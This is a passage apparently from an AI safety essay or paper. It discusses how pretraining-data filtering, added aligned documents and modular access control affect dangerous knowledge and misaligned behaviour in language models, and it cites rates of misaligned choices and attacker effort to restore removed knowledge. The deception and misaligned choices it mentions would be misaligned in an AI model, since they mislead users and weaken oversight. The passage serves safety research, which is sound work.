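The access codes are therefore an extreme case, because they are random and nothing else in the data helps to reconstruct them. Real knowledge overlaps with other knowledge, and the more of it a model can infer from the rest, the fewer bits an attacker has to supply.

Filtering is less suited to preventing behaviour that needs no special knowledge. A model can deceive a user or give reckless advice without knowing any rare facts, so a filter has little to remove. In Tice and colleagues' study, with the HHH prompt, removing text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices after post-training only from 34 to 28 per cent, while adding aligned documents lowered it to 9 per cent.

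Confining dangerous knowledge to separate modules, which a developer can switch on or off, may be a middle way between removing it and suppressing it. Anthropic describes such a method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). If a developer released the weights without those modules, and the rest of the model had not learned the same material, an attacker would have to teach the model that material. If the developer released the modules too, switching them back on could take very few bits.
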